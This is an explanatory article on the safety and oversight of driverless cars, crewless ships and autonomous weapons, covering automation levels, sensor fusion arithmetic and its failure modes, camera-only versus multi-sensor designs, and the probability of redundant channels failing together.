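# Safety and oversight of AI systems that sense and act without a human operator

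## What operating without a human operator means

Driverless taxis and trucks, crewless ships, some drones and some weapons now move through public space with nobody at the controls. Each senses its surroundings through several sensors, interprets the readings with software, picks an action and carries it out. The software usually includes a learned component, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

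Some machines ran without a human operator before machine learning was used to control them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains drive themselves, to show how much a controlled setting helps. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic, whereas a city street has neither. The task is also less clearly defined on a street. A person driving from York to London settles many details on the way without instructions, but when a machine makes the trip, its engineers have to specify those details beforehand or leave them to a learned component. McDermid and colleagues regard decision-making by a machine that lacks a person's grasp of context as the most fundamental safety challenge in the field.

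Driverless taxis supply most of the public evidence. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American fleet, reported about 1,500 cars and more than 250,000 paid trips a week in May 2025. A recall it filed in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, though a recall counts every vehicle with the affected software, whether or not it was carrying passengers. These figures are probably too low by now because fleets have been growing fast. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, reported in a 2026 announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships*, that fully crewless or remotely operated ships remain few, although a growing number have completed trials.

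### Sense, interpret, decide, act

A driverless taxi is approaching a parked van at dusk in the rain, and a pedestrian is half hidden behind the van. The taxi continuously repeats a cycle of four steps.

A system without a human operator starts by sensing, and no single sensor is good enough for the job. Cameras record colour and fine detail, but they do badly in low light and in scenes that mix glare with deep shadow, and they measure depth with limited accuracy and mostly at short range (Molloy and McDermid, 2022, *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*). Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses that bounce back from objects, but fog, heavy rain or spray scatters the pulses. Radar measures distance and closing speed with radio waves and works in fog and darkness, but its picture is coarse, so a stopped car can get lost among the echoes from signs and bridges.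 Satellite positioning works out the vehicle's location from the arrival times of satellite signals, which tunnels block, tall buildings reflect and a jammer can drown out. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal, but their small errors add up, so a position based on them alone drifts.

Next the software interprets the readings. For example, it might identify a patch of pixels and a cluster of lidar returns as a pedestrian eight metres ahead, walking left. Combining data from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. All the estimates together form the world model, the machine's working picture of its surroundings. The software uses an object's label to help predict its movement, since a pedestrian, unlike a litter bin, may step into the road.

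The software then decides what to do, treating its world model as true because, as Molloy and McDermid point out, it has no other source to check the model against. Even a flawless planning algorithm will therefore steer into a pedestrian if the model shows empty road where she stands. Molloy and McDermid call this a hazardous internal system state, one in which the model differs significantly from reality. The word "significantly" is necessary because every model lags the world a little while signals arrive and software processes them, and every sensor has finite resolution.

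Finally, the taxi acts by braking, steering, flashing a light or sounding the horn. This changes the scene and the taxi's place in it, and the cycle begins again with fresh readings.

### Loops, levels and degrees

Three common phrases describe a person's role in this cycle. A person is in the loop if the machine waits for their approval before it acts, on the loop if it acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if it acts when nobody is in a position to step in. The phrases only make sense for a particular decision. A taxi may brake with everybody out of the loop and then, after stopping, wait for somebody in an office to confirm that the object ahead is harmless.

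Cars, ships and weapons each have a more exact vocabulary, and the three vocabularies do not measure the same thing.

The usual reference for cars is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It sorts driving features into levels by how the driver and the system divide the driving task. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole task for a sustained period, so only Levels 3 to 5 count as ADS.

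| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a typically skilled driver could manage |

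The operational design domain is the set of road, speed, weather and light conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Fallback is the response when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave that domain. At Level 3, the automated driving system alerts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. At Level 4, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, without a person's help.

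A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society called the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous. Under SAE International's definition, a car that pulls onto the shoulder has reached a minimal risk condition, and a car that stops in its own lane may have too, depending on the failure and the road. A separate vehicle function can also stop the car in its lane after a catastrophic failure has disabled the ADS. SAE International classes this as a "failure mitigation strategy", although the two kinds of in-lane stop look identical to a driver coming up behind.

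SAE International expressly rejects the common reading of its levels as a ranking of quality. A regulator can learn from the label "Level 4" who is supposed to handle a failure, but not how well it will be handled. A manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. A higher level also doesn't imply a harder task. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system in mixed traffic and bad weather has to meet much greater technical demands.

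For ships, IMO drew up four degrees of autonomy as preliminary definitions, to help it review its existing rules. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* lists them:

- Degree one: automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board to operate the ship and take control.
- Degree two: control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
- Degree three: control from another location, with nobody on board.
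- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale mixes up where the people are with whether software makes the decisions. Degrees two and three, for example, differ only in who is aboard. According to *Autonomous Ships*, a guide from the international shipping association BIMCO, the degrees are not a hierarchy, and a ship can pass through several of them on one voyage.

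IMO's rules no longer use the degrees. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a voluntary code that takes effect on 1 July 2026, applies the word "autonomous" to individual processes or pieces of equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (Shahbakhsh, 2026), a commentary for the trade body Shipping Australia, welcomes the change. One function on a ship may be autonomous while another is under remote control and another still needs people on board, and the arrangement can shift with traffic or weather. This is a good objection to any label for a whole ship, but a weaker one to the driving levels, which apply to a feature while it is engaged and not to the car.

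The definition of an autonomous weapon is also functional, but much narrower. The International Committee of the Red Cross applies the term to weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person launches the weapon or switches it on, its sensors and a stored target profile determine what it strikes and when. The definition doesn't depend on how the weapon travels, so a drone that flies itself but fires only on a person's command falls outside it.

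"Without human intervention" means something different in each field, so calling a ship or a taxi "autonomous" leaves open whether anybody is on duty. In a Level 4 car, nobody has to drive or deal with a failure as long as the car is within its design domain. On a ship, an autonomous function determines its own control actions, but IMO wants crew or remote operators who are always able and prepared to take over. In SAE International's terms, these people look more like the standby user of Level 3 than the passenger of Level 4. For a weapon, the phrase means that no person picks the specific target after activation.

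### What the operator did besides steering

Much of an operator's work, such as noticing faults, is easy to overlook until nobody does it. SAE International gives the example of a sticking brake caliper that pulls a car to the left. With a Level 2 feature engaged, the driver feels the pull and corrects it or switches the feature off. With a Level 4 feature, the automated driving system (ADS) has to recognise the drift, correct it and bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

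Faults in the sensors themselves are harder to catch. Molloy and McDermid report that total camera failure is now rather rare, but that manufacturers control intermittent failures and processing errors less well, and that software has difficulty identifying faults on the analogue side while the vehicle is running. Experienced operators could often compensate by adjusting the sensor or judging the scene for themselves, but not always. Molloy and McDermid cite infamous cases in which trained people misread their instruments, involving the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 and the radar set of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald. Human operators were fallible, but they provided a separate check on the sensors, and an ADS needs some substitute for it.

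Operators also recognise situations that nobody specified. Without an operator, engineers do part of this work by trying to list hazardous scenarios in advance. Learned components do another part, but according to Molloy and McDermid, they often fail to generalise beyond their training data and are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in it. The mismatch between training data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. A person at a distance can also do some of the work. In another of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant gets involved only because the car stopped, and would not have been alerted if the software had confidently classified a real obstacle as a bag.

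At Level 4, the ADS handles the fallback itself instead of relying on a person to take over. The argument for this is moral as well as commercial. Molloy and McDermid consider it neither reasonable nor ethical to expect a driver to supervise an automated lane-keeping system, because the driver may not know whether or why a component is failing. McDermid and colleagues want designers to keep a system safe even outside its intended conditions wherever handing control back to a person is impracticable or unethical. They add that ordinary breakdowns, such as lost communication or propulsion, are harder to manage with no human present. Stopping is also a less obvious response on water than on a road. The IMO asks for predefined fallback states, which designers must test against the risk of harm to people, other ships and the marine environment. Depending on the assessment, a ship may need more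 than one independent fallback state available at any time.

Police officers and bystanders are used to finding somebody behind the wheel. SAE International makes the fleet's operations staff, who may be far away, responsible for answering to police, emergency responders and other authorities. Its non-exhaustive list of their functions mentions customers and authorities but not passers-by who want the car moved. The vehicle must still handle anything that has to happen within seconds. McDermid and colleagues say designers should specify behaviours such as giving way to emergency services, and they cite the crash of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco in August 2023 as a sign that vehicles do not always give way.

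SAE International defines roles in technical terms and warns that "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law, so a car's automation level does not determine who is legally responsible for a collision. At sea, the IMO keeps the traditional rule that a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. A driverless taxi has no master, so lawmakers have to give the legal duties to someone else, most obviously the company that built or runs the system. In 2022, Molloy and McDermid described the Law Commission in Britain as working towards rules that would make manufacturers responsible for safety.

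### The people who remain

Many people are still involved in operating a car without a driver. Designers choose the operational design domain, and SAE International acknowledges that revenue and risk management, as well as technical limits, can shape that choice. Engineers send out software updates that can change a vehicle's behaviour overnight, which Molloy and McDermid identify as a problem for oversight. Mechanics repair the vehicles, and fleet staff check that each one is fit for service, engage the ADS at the start of a shift and disengage it at the end.

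Remote staff can either assist a vehicle or drive it. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives advice or confirmation while the vehicle controls its own motion. For example, an assistant might draw a new path around unannounced roadworks, which the ADS then drives. In remote driving, a person elsewhere controls the motion directly, and SAE International does not count this as driving automation. SAE also advises against the word "unmanned", since an empty vehicle may or may not have a remote driver. A car that normally drives itself is only Level 3 if it relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even if nobody is inside.

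## How sensors and learned components are combined, and where the combination can fail

In a driverless taxi, software has to compare the camera images with the radar echoes because no person does. Engineers can combine the sensor data before it is interpreted, partway through interpretation, or after each sensor's own software has produced a result. The choice affects how much information is kept and which errors reach the combined result.

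### Where the data meet

Early fusion merges raw measurements. For example, the software might project each lidar point into the camera image and give the point the colour of the pixel it lands on. Weak evidence can then add up, since a few stray lidar returns and a faint dark patch may together suggest a pedestrian when neither would alone. But the system has to move a lot of data and keep its sensors very accurately aligned in space and time. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detection methods for driverless vehicles, lists the need for precise calibration and heavy computing as drawbacks of early fusion.

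In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which outputs boxes with a position, a label and a confidence score. A final step matches the boxes across sensors and combines them. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion for road vehicles, writes this step as Z = G(z₁, z₂, …), where each z is one sensor's finished output. G never receives anything a detector has discarded. For example, if both detectors discard objects that score below 0.3, and the camera's detector gives a pedestrian 0.28 while the lidar's gives her 0.25, G receives nothing about her. However, late fusion needs little bandwidth and lets an engineer read each sensor's output separately, and the review rates it as robust to missing data.

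Many current systems combine sensor data at a middle stage of processing, using learned features. A feature is a set of numbers that a trained network computes for a patch of image or a cluster of lidar points, and no engineer has defined what the numbers mean. To combine features from different sensors, the software needs a common space, usually a bird's-eye-view grid, which is a top-down map of the ground around the car divided into cells.

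Lidar points have a position in three dimensions, so assigning them to grid cells is easy. A camera pixel gives a direction but not a distance. In one method, the network estimates the depth at each pixel and places the pixel's features at that distance along its line of sight. If the estimate is 10% too long for an object 50 m away, the features land 5 m too far out, which is two or three cells on a grid with 2 m cells. Another method starts from each grid cell and combines features, using learned weights, from the places in the camera images where that patch of ground would appear. Later layers of the network use the gridded features to output detections. The software can also shift the previous grid by the distance the car has moved and add it to the current one, which gives the system a short memory.

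*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, recommends this middle stage for merging within one vehicle, with a separate raw-data path only where the safety argument requires one, such as emergency braking that reads the radar directly. This seems sensible for accuracy, but it makes the system harder to inspect. With late fusion, an engineer can see that the camera detected a cyclist and the lidar did not. With feature fusion, the network's learned weights set the balance between the sensors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can query this balance before deployment.

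### Combining two estimates of one distance

The basic arithmetic of fusion is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to an obstacle, and their errors are random, bell-shaped and independent of each other. Call the readings z₁ and z₂ and their standard deviations, the typical sizes of the errors, σ₁ and σ₂. The best estimate x weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, σ²:

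x = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

The fused estimate has its own standard deviation, σ, given by:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Combining two estimates, each weighted according to its uncertainty, in theory always gives a more precise result than either estimate alone. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for tracking, repeats this weighting at every time step and treats its own prediction of the object's position as one more estimate.

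Suppose the camera measures the distance to the obstacle as 40 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the radar measures it as 50 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The inverse variances are 1 and 25, so the radar gets 25 times the camera's weight. The fused distance is (40 + 25 × 50) ÷ 26, or about 49.6 m, and its stated standard deviation is about 0.2 m.

If the radar is right, this is a good answer. But the radar may have measured a lorry parked behind the obstacle. In that case the obstacle is at 40 m, and the car plans its braking with almost ten metres more road than it has. The stated deviation of 20 cm gives the planner no reason for caution, because the formula for σ does not include the readings themselves. The deviation would be 20 cm even if the two sensors agreed perfectly.

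A separate consistency test detects the conflict. If both sensors measure the same object with their stated accuracy, the difference between their readings should have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02 m. Here the difference is 10 m. Dividing it by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives about 96, a value that should exceed 6.6 only once in a hundred times. Something is clearly wrong, but the result is the same whether the camera was wrong, the radar was wrong, or each correctly measured a different object.

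When two sensors disagree, the software needs further information to choose between them, such as a third sensor or the object's recent track. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a car in a storm whose camera readings repeatedly fail a check against the filter's predictions while its radar readings pass. The software increases the camera's assumed deviation so that it relies more on the radar, then restores the camera's weight when the rain clears. But predictions built mostly from radar readings will tend to agree with the radar even when it is faulty. A car could instead always act on the nearer reading, but then every false near reading would make it brake, and Molloy and McDermid note that braking for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision.

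Independence is the other assumption that often fails. Take two estimates with a deviation of 1 m each. If their errors are independent, the fused deviation is about 0.7 m. If both estimates came from the same underlying data, the second adds nothing and the true figure is still 1 m, but the formula will report 0.7 m anyway. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a more cautious rule, called covariance intersection, when engineers don't know how closely two errors are related:

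1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂², with w between 0 and 1

Because the weights add up to one, combining two copies of the same estimate leaves the deviation at 1 m. The rule loses some precision when the errors are independent. It protects only against counting the same evidence twice, so it would not have helped the car with a radar reading of the wrong object.

### Failures that arise from combining

Sensors can all work properly and still produce a wrong picture together. The simplest cause is a disagreement about time. At 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, a clock offset of 50 milliseconds puts a stationary object 1.5 m from its true position relative to the car. Jellum, Bryne and colleagues (2022), in *The Syncline Model*, approximate the worst-case error as

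v × t + d × r × t

where v is the vehicle's speed, t the clock error, d the distance to the object and r the rate at which the vehicle turns. With their values for a car (30 m/s, an object 50 m away and a turn of 17.3 degrees a second), the same 50 milliseconds produces about 2.3 m of error. On those values, the clock becomes the main source of error for sensors accurate to 10 cm once it is more than about 2 milliseconds out. Software that stamps each measurement on arrival, and not when the sensor took it, can be wrong by hundreds of milliseconds. Jellum and colleagues checked their model against simulations and left tests on real vehicles for later. The remedy is well known: stamp each measurement at the source, keep a short history, and insert late arrivals where they belong.

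Delay can do harm even when every clock is correct. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) studied the open driving system Apollo, whose fusion step waits for a lidar scan before it adds the camera and radar data. At ten scans a second, the system drops any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process, and processing time rises with the number of objects the software detects. Altering lidar data to produce extra detections raised the average delay in lidar detection by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9%. The predicted paths of other road users then deviated significantly. The car is therefore most likely to lose frames in crowded scenes, where losing them is most dangerous.

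Misalignment has a similar effect in space. If a camera and a lidar differ by half a degree about which way is straight ahead, they will place an object 80 m away about 0.7 m apart. That could make a cyclist at the edge of the lane appear to be on the verge. Factory calibration can become inaccurate because temperature, wear and firmware updates can shift a sensor's parameters. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* warns that a yaw drift of one milliradian, about 0.06 degrees, can become a metre of error at long range, but the error is that large only at about a kilometre. At 80 m it would be 8 cm. A filter can also treat the misalignment as one more unknown and estimate it while the vehicle is driving.

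Software also has to decide which detections belong to the same object. It usually starts with a gate, a region around an object's predicted position, and ignores detections outside it. A gate that is too narrow can split one pedestrian into two objects, and one that is too wide can admit detections of someone nearby. When two pedestrians cross paths inside each other's gates, a tracker that always picks the best overall match may swap their identities and give each the other's direction of travel. More careful methods update both tracks with a weighted mixture of the detections until the ambiguity clears, or compare clothing colour and texture. Mismatches between sensors are probably worse than swaps between pedestrians. If the software attaches a passing car's radar speed to a pedestrian's camera box, it creates an object that does not exist, even though both measurements are correct.

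A network may also learn to depend on one sensor more than its designers intended. Training rewards whatever reduces the average error, so if lidar is the better guide in most training scenes, training does little to teach the network to manage without it. *LiteFusion* (2025), which proposes a detector built around the camera, argues that fused detectors are fragile when a sensor fails because they rely too heavily on lidar. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that a blocked lidar or camera can also severely degrade what the network extracts from the sensor that still works. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) traces large losses of accuracy to the same kind of dependence and proposes separate camera, lidar and joint decoders. Each paper proposes its own fix, which is a reason to stress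 the problem, but all three agree on its cause.

According to *SARFusion* (2026), the more reliable sensor can differ between objects in the same frame, depending on distance, occlusion and the number of lidar returns, so one overall setting for how far to trust each sensor would not be enough. Checking whether a sensor is connected would also miss some faults. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes sensors that remain present, synchronised and calibrated while delivering blurred images or spurious points. The network still converts these into features of the expected shape, and the fusion step accepts them. Hiding one sensor's data at random during training, a common precaution, prepares the network better for a missing input than for a misleading one.

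Many vehicles add a stored map of lanes, kerbs and signals to the live data. A map is useful when snow hides the markings, but it shows the road as it was on the day of the survey. If a road crew has since moved the lane, the map gives a precise but wrong position with no sign of error, much like the radar in the example above. A stale map can also defeat the consistency test. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* names a shared map as one reason two estimates may not be independent. Two position estimates that both rely on the old map will agree, and the software will treat their agreement as confirmation.

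### Failures of learned components

Distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and conditions of use, affects systems that combine sensors as well as those that use only one. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors that merge features on a bird's-eye-view grid degrade significantly when conditions change. Researchers train and test many such detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. A high score on nuScenes does not show how well a detector will work on a rural road in a Norwegian winter.

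Molloy and McDermid usefully separate three sources of doubt. A model may fit its task imperfectly even in good conditions. The input may be poor, for example because the lens is dirty. Or the vehicle may be in a situation outside the model's intended scope. More training data of the same kind can reduce the first problem but not the last, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish between the three.

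A network's confidence score is a weak guide to whether its label is correct. A network might label an object a pedestrian with 93% confidence, but that figure is only meaningful if about 93 out of 100 objects with that score really are pedestrians. Engineers can check this on data they kept out of training and rescale the scores to fit. The correction relies on new data resembling the data used for rescaling, so it is least dependable under distribution shift, when accurate scores matter most.

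The fusion formula also carries overconfidence into the fused estimate. In the earlier example of the obstacle at 40 m or 50 m, suppose the camera's network reports a standard deviation of 0.2 m when the true value is 1 m. The formula then gives both readings equal weight and places the obstacle at 45 m, where neither sensor detected anything, with a stated standard deviation of 14 cm.

Some objects belong to no category in the training set. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to give a fallen wardrobe one of those labels or treat it as background, and treating it as background marks the space as drivable. Systems can reduce this risk by also estimating which cells of the grid are occupied, regardless of what occupies them. Lidar is useful here because solid objects reflect laser pulses whether or not the classifier recognizes them. But the car then has to predict the movement of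 something it can't identify, and the right prediction for a wardrobe differs from the right one for a person crouching in a costume.

A label can also change from one frame to the next. Since predicted paths depend on labels, an object that alternates between "vehicle" and "bicycle" gets a different path each time. The problem is worse if the tracker starts a new record whenever the label changes, because it then loses the positions it used to work out the object's speed. Trackers often require several detections before they accept a new object. At ten frames a second, waiting for three frames takes at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m. An unstable label could cause that delay repeatedly. Molloy and McDermid mention misclassification leading to a wrong predicted path as one factor in the investigation of a fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, Arizona.

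A car can see everything correctly and still do the wrong thing. McDermid and colleagues use a separate safety analysis for these errors, which looks for decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect world model. For example, a car may correctly identify an ambulance behind it but stop exactly where the ambulance needs to pass. Better sensors would not prevent this kind of error, and detection scores in test results do not measure it.

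### Why conventional verification does not fit

Safety engineers traditionally start with a written requirement, trace it to the part of the design that meets it, then inspect that part and test it against the requirement. This works for a brake controller because engineers can specify the force it should apply for every valid input.

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians, so training examples take the place of a definition. As McDermid and colleagues put it, the objectives are not directly defined. This undermines each step of the traditional method. An engineer who inspects the component finds millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement such as "people may carry umbrellas". A test can show that the network recognised the people in the test images, but without a definition, engineers have no principled way to decide whether those images covered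 every relevant kind of person. Molloy and McDermid consider it difficult, if not impossible, to show deterministically that such a component's outputs will be correct. Retraining makes this harder because it can alter behaviour in cases that nobody intended to change.

Engineers can still set many requirements around the component, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians within a given distance or a maximum rate of false alarms that trigger emergency braking. Molloy and McDermid derive such limits by asking, for each function, what would happen if it were absent when needed, present when not needed, or performed incorrectly. These requirements are statistical, though, and the evidence that the component meets them depends on how well the test data represent real road conditions.

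Designers can also move part of the behaviour out of the learned weights. Cao and colleagues built a map that assigns a reliability to the camera and to the lidar in every cell around the car, based only on the cell's distance, its direction, and the density of lidar points there. Before deployment, an engineer can look up the reliability assigned to each sensor at any location. Adding the map to four existing detectors improved their accuracy by up to 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The gain in transparency is modest. The map influences the balance between the sensors, but learned weights still adjust it, and the rest of the network remains as opaque as before.

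### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

Because combining sensors causes so many problems, a developer might prefer to avoid it. Tesla has pursued driverless taxis that rely on cameras, without lidar (a laser sensor). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a fool's errand (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026). Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar.

The familiar argument for cameras alone is that people drive with their eyes. Roads, signs and signals suit human vision, and cameras are fairly cheap and robust. A less familiar argument seems stronger. Every additional kind of sensor brings another clock, another alignment to maintain and another set of detections to match, and it can contradict the others with no sure way to settle who is right. A car without radar could never have faced the choice between 40 m and 50 m. (It would also have had no warning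 if the camera was the one at fault.)

Adding a sensor does not automatically improve a system much. *LiteFusion* reports that feeding raw lidar points directly into a camera-based detector improved its accuracy by only 0.9 points, and concludes that the lidar data needed different handling.

In a 2026 talk covered in TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agreed that human drivers prove eyes can be enough, and called cameras a very reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he argued that a driverless service has to outperform human drivers, and that with "weak sensing" safety stops improving "way too early". He gave the example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to the depot using its remaining sensors after a branch caught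 in its wipers blocked a camera lens.

Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, made a related point to TechRadar, arguing that camera-based start-ups reach 90% performance quickly but that the remaining cases are the ones that matter once the driver is gone. Waymo and Motional have built their businesses on multi-sensor cars and Tesla has built its business on cameras, so all of these statements come from companies with a commercial interest in the question.

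Cao and colleagues, who work at a university, made a more independent comparison. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found.

| Distance from the car | Neither found it | Only lidar found it | Only the camera found it | Both found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 5% | 14% | 10% | 71% |
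| 10 to 30 m | 20% | 23% | 11% | 46% |
| 30 to 50 m | 35% | 27% | 8% | 30% |
| Over 50 m | 58% | 19% | 4% | 19% |
| All distances | 31% | 22% | 9% | 38% |

Lidar detected far more of the camera's misses than the camera did of lidar's, especially beyond 10 m. The camera helped mainly with small objects. It alone detected 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks. The sensors also tended to miss the same objects, as the share missed by both was higher than the roughly 21% expected if their misses were independent.

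On the same 100-point scale for overall accuracy, the best of the three camera detectors scored 55.0 and the lidar detector 65.5, while four detectors that combined the two sensors scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The weakest camera detector scored 29.8, so better software alone had gained about 25 points, more than the roughly 17 points that still separated the best camera detector from the best combined one.

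The study is limited evidence about Tesla or Waymo because it used published research detectors, a 32-beam lidar and no radar, and it counted detected objects, not collisions. Tesla's networks are private, and their training data may well let them recover distances that the research detector could not. Even so, lidar finds many objects in public tests that cameras miss, so the burden seems to be on developers who leave it out to show that better software finds those objects. Adding cameras would not eliminate common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent channels. Darkness or low sun can degrade every camera facing the same way, while lidar and radar supply their own illumination.

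## What probability theory says about redundancy and testing

A developer who fits lidar and radar as well as cameras usually hopes to gain redundancy as well as better detection scores. If each of two sensing channels can keep the car safe while the other is failing, the car is in danger only when both fail together, which ought to be very rare. Weast (2020) quantified this argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. Weast worked for Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, which had a commercial interest in the result.

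### Two channels and p squared

Weast has in mind one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely by itself. Suppose each fails with probability p, and a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely. Then:

P(both fail) = p × p = p²

If p is 1 in 10,000 per hour, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Weast counts only failures that could lead to a crash, so overlooking an object 50 m off the road does not count. By Weast's figures, human drivers have an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours. The pair of channels would therefore be 2,000 times safer (the paper gives 10,000, which appears to be a mistake).

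The calculation is attractive mainly because it makes testing practical. Weast estimates that 100 cars could demonstrate 10,000 hours between failures for each channel in a few months, whereas no fleet could demonstrate 100 million hours for the whole system.

The channels have to stay separate until the car decides what to do, so Weast would count a system that merges learned features partway through as a single channel, with redundant sensors but no independence. Squaring an hourly failure probability p treats each hour as one trial, but failures can be much shorter or longer than an hour. If they last a second, two in the same hour will seldom overlap, so the chance that both channels are down together is lower than p², while a blocked sensor that goes unnoticed for a day makes it higher.

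### When failures share a cause

Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. With p still at 1 in 10,000, the shared cause produces 5 joint failures per million hours. The other 95% coincide by chance less than once in 100 million hours, which hardly changes the total. The joint rate is about 500 times higher than independence predicts, and on Weast's figures the car is 4 times safer than a human driver instead of 2,000 times.

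If engineers make each channel ten times more reliable but the shared fraction of failures stays at 5%, the pair becomes about ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected if the channels failed independently. A third channel adds almost nothing if the same cause disables all three.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a more general formula for two equally reliable channels:

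P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

ρ is the correlation between the channels' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. A correlation of 0.05 gives the same 5 in a million. For p² to be roughly right, ρ has to be about as small as p, which is 1 in 10,000 in this example. Gottschalk and colleagues say that even a correlation as low as 0.01 is rare in nature.

Shared causes of failure are easy to find. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that software sometimes struggles to separate stationary objects from the background, so radar and lidar may both fail to recognise the same object. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which Weast cites, describes some pairs of sensors as having completely uncorrelated errors. Its example is radar, which stray metal objects can confuse, and cameras, which bad weather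 impairs. But it also says that cameras and lidar both seem to perform worse in fog, heavy rain and snow. Weast's second channel might therefore have to rely on radar alone in a snowstorm.

The 2017 paper therefore assumes only approximate independence, meaning that the joint failure rate is at most c times the product of the separate rates. This assumption is more realistic, but someone still has to estimate c. In the example with 5% shared failures, c is about 500.

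### Why separately built software fails on the same inputs

Two redundant channels can fail together even if they share no parts, power supply or code. Aerospace engineers faced this problem when they considered having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why voting would improve reliability less than hoped.

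Imagine a large pool of programmers who all write to the same specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of their programs that get it wrong, which amounts to a measure of how hard x is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term and omits the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

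For example, suppose that on 99% of inputs no program fails, and that on each of the remaining 1%, one program in ten fails. A typical program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. The true figure is 1% × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, even though the programmers never copied each other's mistakes. It is higher because any input that makes one program fail must be a hard one, and the other program faces the same input.

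Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a hypothetical case in which inputs varied in difficulty, but none caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs had failed independently, a vote among five would have cut failures by a factor of more than 100,000, but in this case the vote cut them only about a hundredfold. When some inputs cause more than half the programs to fail, adding programs to the vote can make the system worse. Their results are averages over many possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may still fail on entirely different inputs.

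They had no measurements, but an experiment by Knight and Leveson soon provided some. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

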